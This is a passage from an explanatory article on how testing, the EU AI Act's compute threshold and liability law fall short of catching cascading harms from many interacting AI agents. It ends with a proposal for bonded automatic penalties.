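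Testing can miss rare disasters. If a population collapses in one run out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A company also can't test the unknown agents that its own agents will meet online. Testing is still the most practical approach for a company that controls all its agents, because the company can act on what it finds. On the open internet, Bariach and Law's approach has a better chance of reaching untested agents, although it is far from ready.

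### The gap in the law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "systemic risk" as large-scale harm from the advanced capabilities of a general-purpose AI model, not as the breakdown of a whole system of agents. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

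The small open models used in several of the group experiments fall far below this threshold. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has many users. But a model's classification does not depend on how its agents are connected, and agents running on ten different small models could cause a cascade even if none of those models qualified.

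A developer covered by the Act might still test many copies of its model together as part of its duty to assess risks, but these tests would leave out agents running on other companies' models. Franklin and Rachman (2026) point out in *Q&A* that laws and regulations are designed for individuals and organisations, not for swarms.

Suing someone after the harm may not work either. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that a court must first establish which AI caused the harm, which is difficult when agents can copy themselves, split and merge. Even a single agent may consist of several copies of different models.

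In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, 2026), the legal scholar Eric Alston considers harm that arises when many agents interact, though each is harmless alone. The agents' owners may also be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Alston proposes automatic penalties, set up in advance and backed by a bond. In the fishing example, each captain might deposit 5,000 before leaving the harbour, so that an inspector could collect the fine without finding the captain or going to court. The whole fleet's deposits would tie up 500,000. If all 100 boats together caused the harm, with no single boat at fault, the rules would have to state in advance how much each captain should lose.
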